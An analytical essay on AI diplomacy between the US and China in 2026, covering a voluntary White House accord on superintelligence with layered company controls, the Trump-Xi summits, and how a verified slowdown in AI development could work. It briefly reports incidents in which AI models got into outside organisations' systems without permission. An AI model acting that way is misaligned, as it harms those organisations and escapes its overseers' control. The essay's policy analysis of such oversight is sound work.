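On September 29, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

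- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

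The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Reactions differed even among its supporters. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

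The four layers are sensible responses to problems AI companies had been having. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that safety staff could report to directly might have heard those warnings.

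But a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty, and nothing in the four layers slows anyone down. Basu sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The outside auditor is also a weaker version of the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted.

The accord shows that the administration backed some safety measures despite the rivalry with China. But those measures took the companies very little time, and the administration left the companies to carry them out.

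On October 2, a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal. This did not quite reverse his earlier position, because he had agreed only that the two governments would exchange views and warnings, which is much less than working together on safety or accepting common rules.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on November 19, in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

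In the official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to "prevent the security risks of AI", and Trump names "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel or a new session of the AI dialogue, which China had expected in November.

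Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved when armed forces use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account mentions no such agreement, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work.

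Bessent also described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chooses its own target would break the first rule, but might not break the second if a general had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day without checking them.

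In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer promise. They agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing.

The results of the two meetings therefore differ a great deal in how much weight they can bear:

| Subject | Who recorded or reported it |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments, in writing |
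| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | China, in writing, as something still to be concluded |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | The United States, in writing |
| Keeping AI under human control | China, in writing, as Xi's view |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Press reports, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) |
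| Slower development | Nobody |

The two countries continued to compete throughout this period. The new US limits on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on the day the presidents met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two holding hands and hugging briefly while disputes over chips remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test the goodwill.

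Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may be right that agreements are separate from competition when they don't slow either side down. A slowdown is harder to separate from competition, because each side would have to give up some progress and trust the other to do the same.

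### What a mutual slowdown would have to verify

The United States and China have to define a slowdown before anyone can check that it is happening. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht points out that even the American companies have not agreed on a definition. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between building new models and running existing ones.

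Chips are the easiest thing to count because few factories can make advanced ones, and inspectors could compare what those factories ship with what they find in data centres. But if inspectors couldn't find even 5% of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, the missing 45,000 would have about as much computing power as 34,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The United States already knows a good deal about where Nvidia's chips go, but Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200s it could buy while it built up its own chip industry. Inspectors would therefore increasingly depend on Chinese records.

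Large data centres, such as Huawei's at Horinger, are also hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, and a Chinese company can train a model in another country.

Checking a training run therefore requires access to the computers. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of the whole run to inspectors, who would repeat a few stretches to see whether they got the same results. Inspectors could detect a false account of how a company trained a model, but they would learn nothing about chips they didn't know existed.

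Progress in software is much harder to check. A better algorithm might be a few lines of code, and a researcher can develop it in an ordinary office. It also weakens any limit on hardware. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s when an agreement begins, and that better algorithms cut this fourfold each year, the rate Amodei estimated. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the project soon becomes much easier to hide:

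| Time since the agreement | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 1 year | 25,000 | 35 megawatts |
| 2 years | 6,250 | 9 megawatts |
| 3 years | 1,560 | 2 megawatts |

The project would need a site somewhat larger than Horinger at the start, but after two years it would fit in an ordinary data centre. The Huawei chips that inspectors failed to find would be too few for it at first, but more than enough after a year. To keep the project from training the same model, the two governments would have to cut the permitted size of a training run by three-quarters every year, or find another way to slow progress in software.

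They might be able to do that through hardware. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so limiting the computing power that companies use for research would slow software progress too. It is uncertain by how much, especially if AI gets better at choosing which experiments are worth running. China's chips use more power for the same work, which would make a hidden Chinese project somewhat easier to find than these figures suggest.

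Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their research. This would be among the hardest rules to check from abroad, because satellites can't show whether researchers in Hangzhou or San Francisco are using a model during the wait. An inspector would have to work inside the company and read its records, and both governments would worry that a foreign inspector was there to steal the model.

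Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks such tools are essential where there is little trust, but he calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. The moratorium game suggests that verification would not have to be perfect if both countries feared a race enough.

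### Whether the two governments might go further

Analysts writing in September and October disagreed about what stands in the way of an agreement. Ten days before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) mainly concluded that people should not rule out the two leaders doing so either.

Leicht put more weight on problems within the United States. A slowdown needs the government to let companies coordinate and to compel those that refuse to take part, but Trump had indicated he wasn't interested and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Some people thought the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Leicht added that if one major developer refused to slow down, the risk would be almost as high as without a slowdown.

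Singer was more hopeful about China. He thought its rejection of a slowdown probably reflected anger at American attempts to contain it rather than a permanent position, and that it might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The change in tone between Guo's remarks in September and Xi's in November fits this view only weakly, because Chinese leaders have promised "controllable" AI since 2017 and Xi still didn't propose slowing down.

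Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du are more pessimistic about a slowdown in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They call the situation a prisoner's dilemma because Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears that slowing down would leave China further behind.

Those fears are real, but they are about slowing down alone, and a country in a trust dilemma would have them too. The public record doesn't show which dilemma the two countries are in, because neither government appears to have offered to slow down if the other did.

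Zhang and Du are more persuasive about what the two countries can do anyway. The United States would benefit from stopping an AI-driven cyberattack before it spreads through software that both countries use, and it doesn't have to trust China, share its best models or slow down to do so. China has the same interest. The two governments accepted something close to this in September, and it would be useful if they made it work. But it deals with accidents after they begin, while Amodei worries that AI will improve faster than anyone can learn to control it.

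The rivalry also doesn't explain everything the governments have refused to do. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global rules on AI in general. At home, he chose a voluntary accord over binding rules that would have reduced the American lead only slightly. He might well have turned down a slowdown even if China were years behind.

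Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on November 30 that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, although the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.
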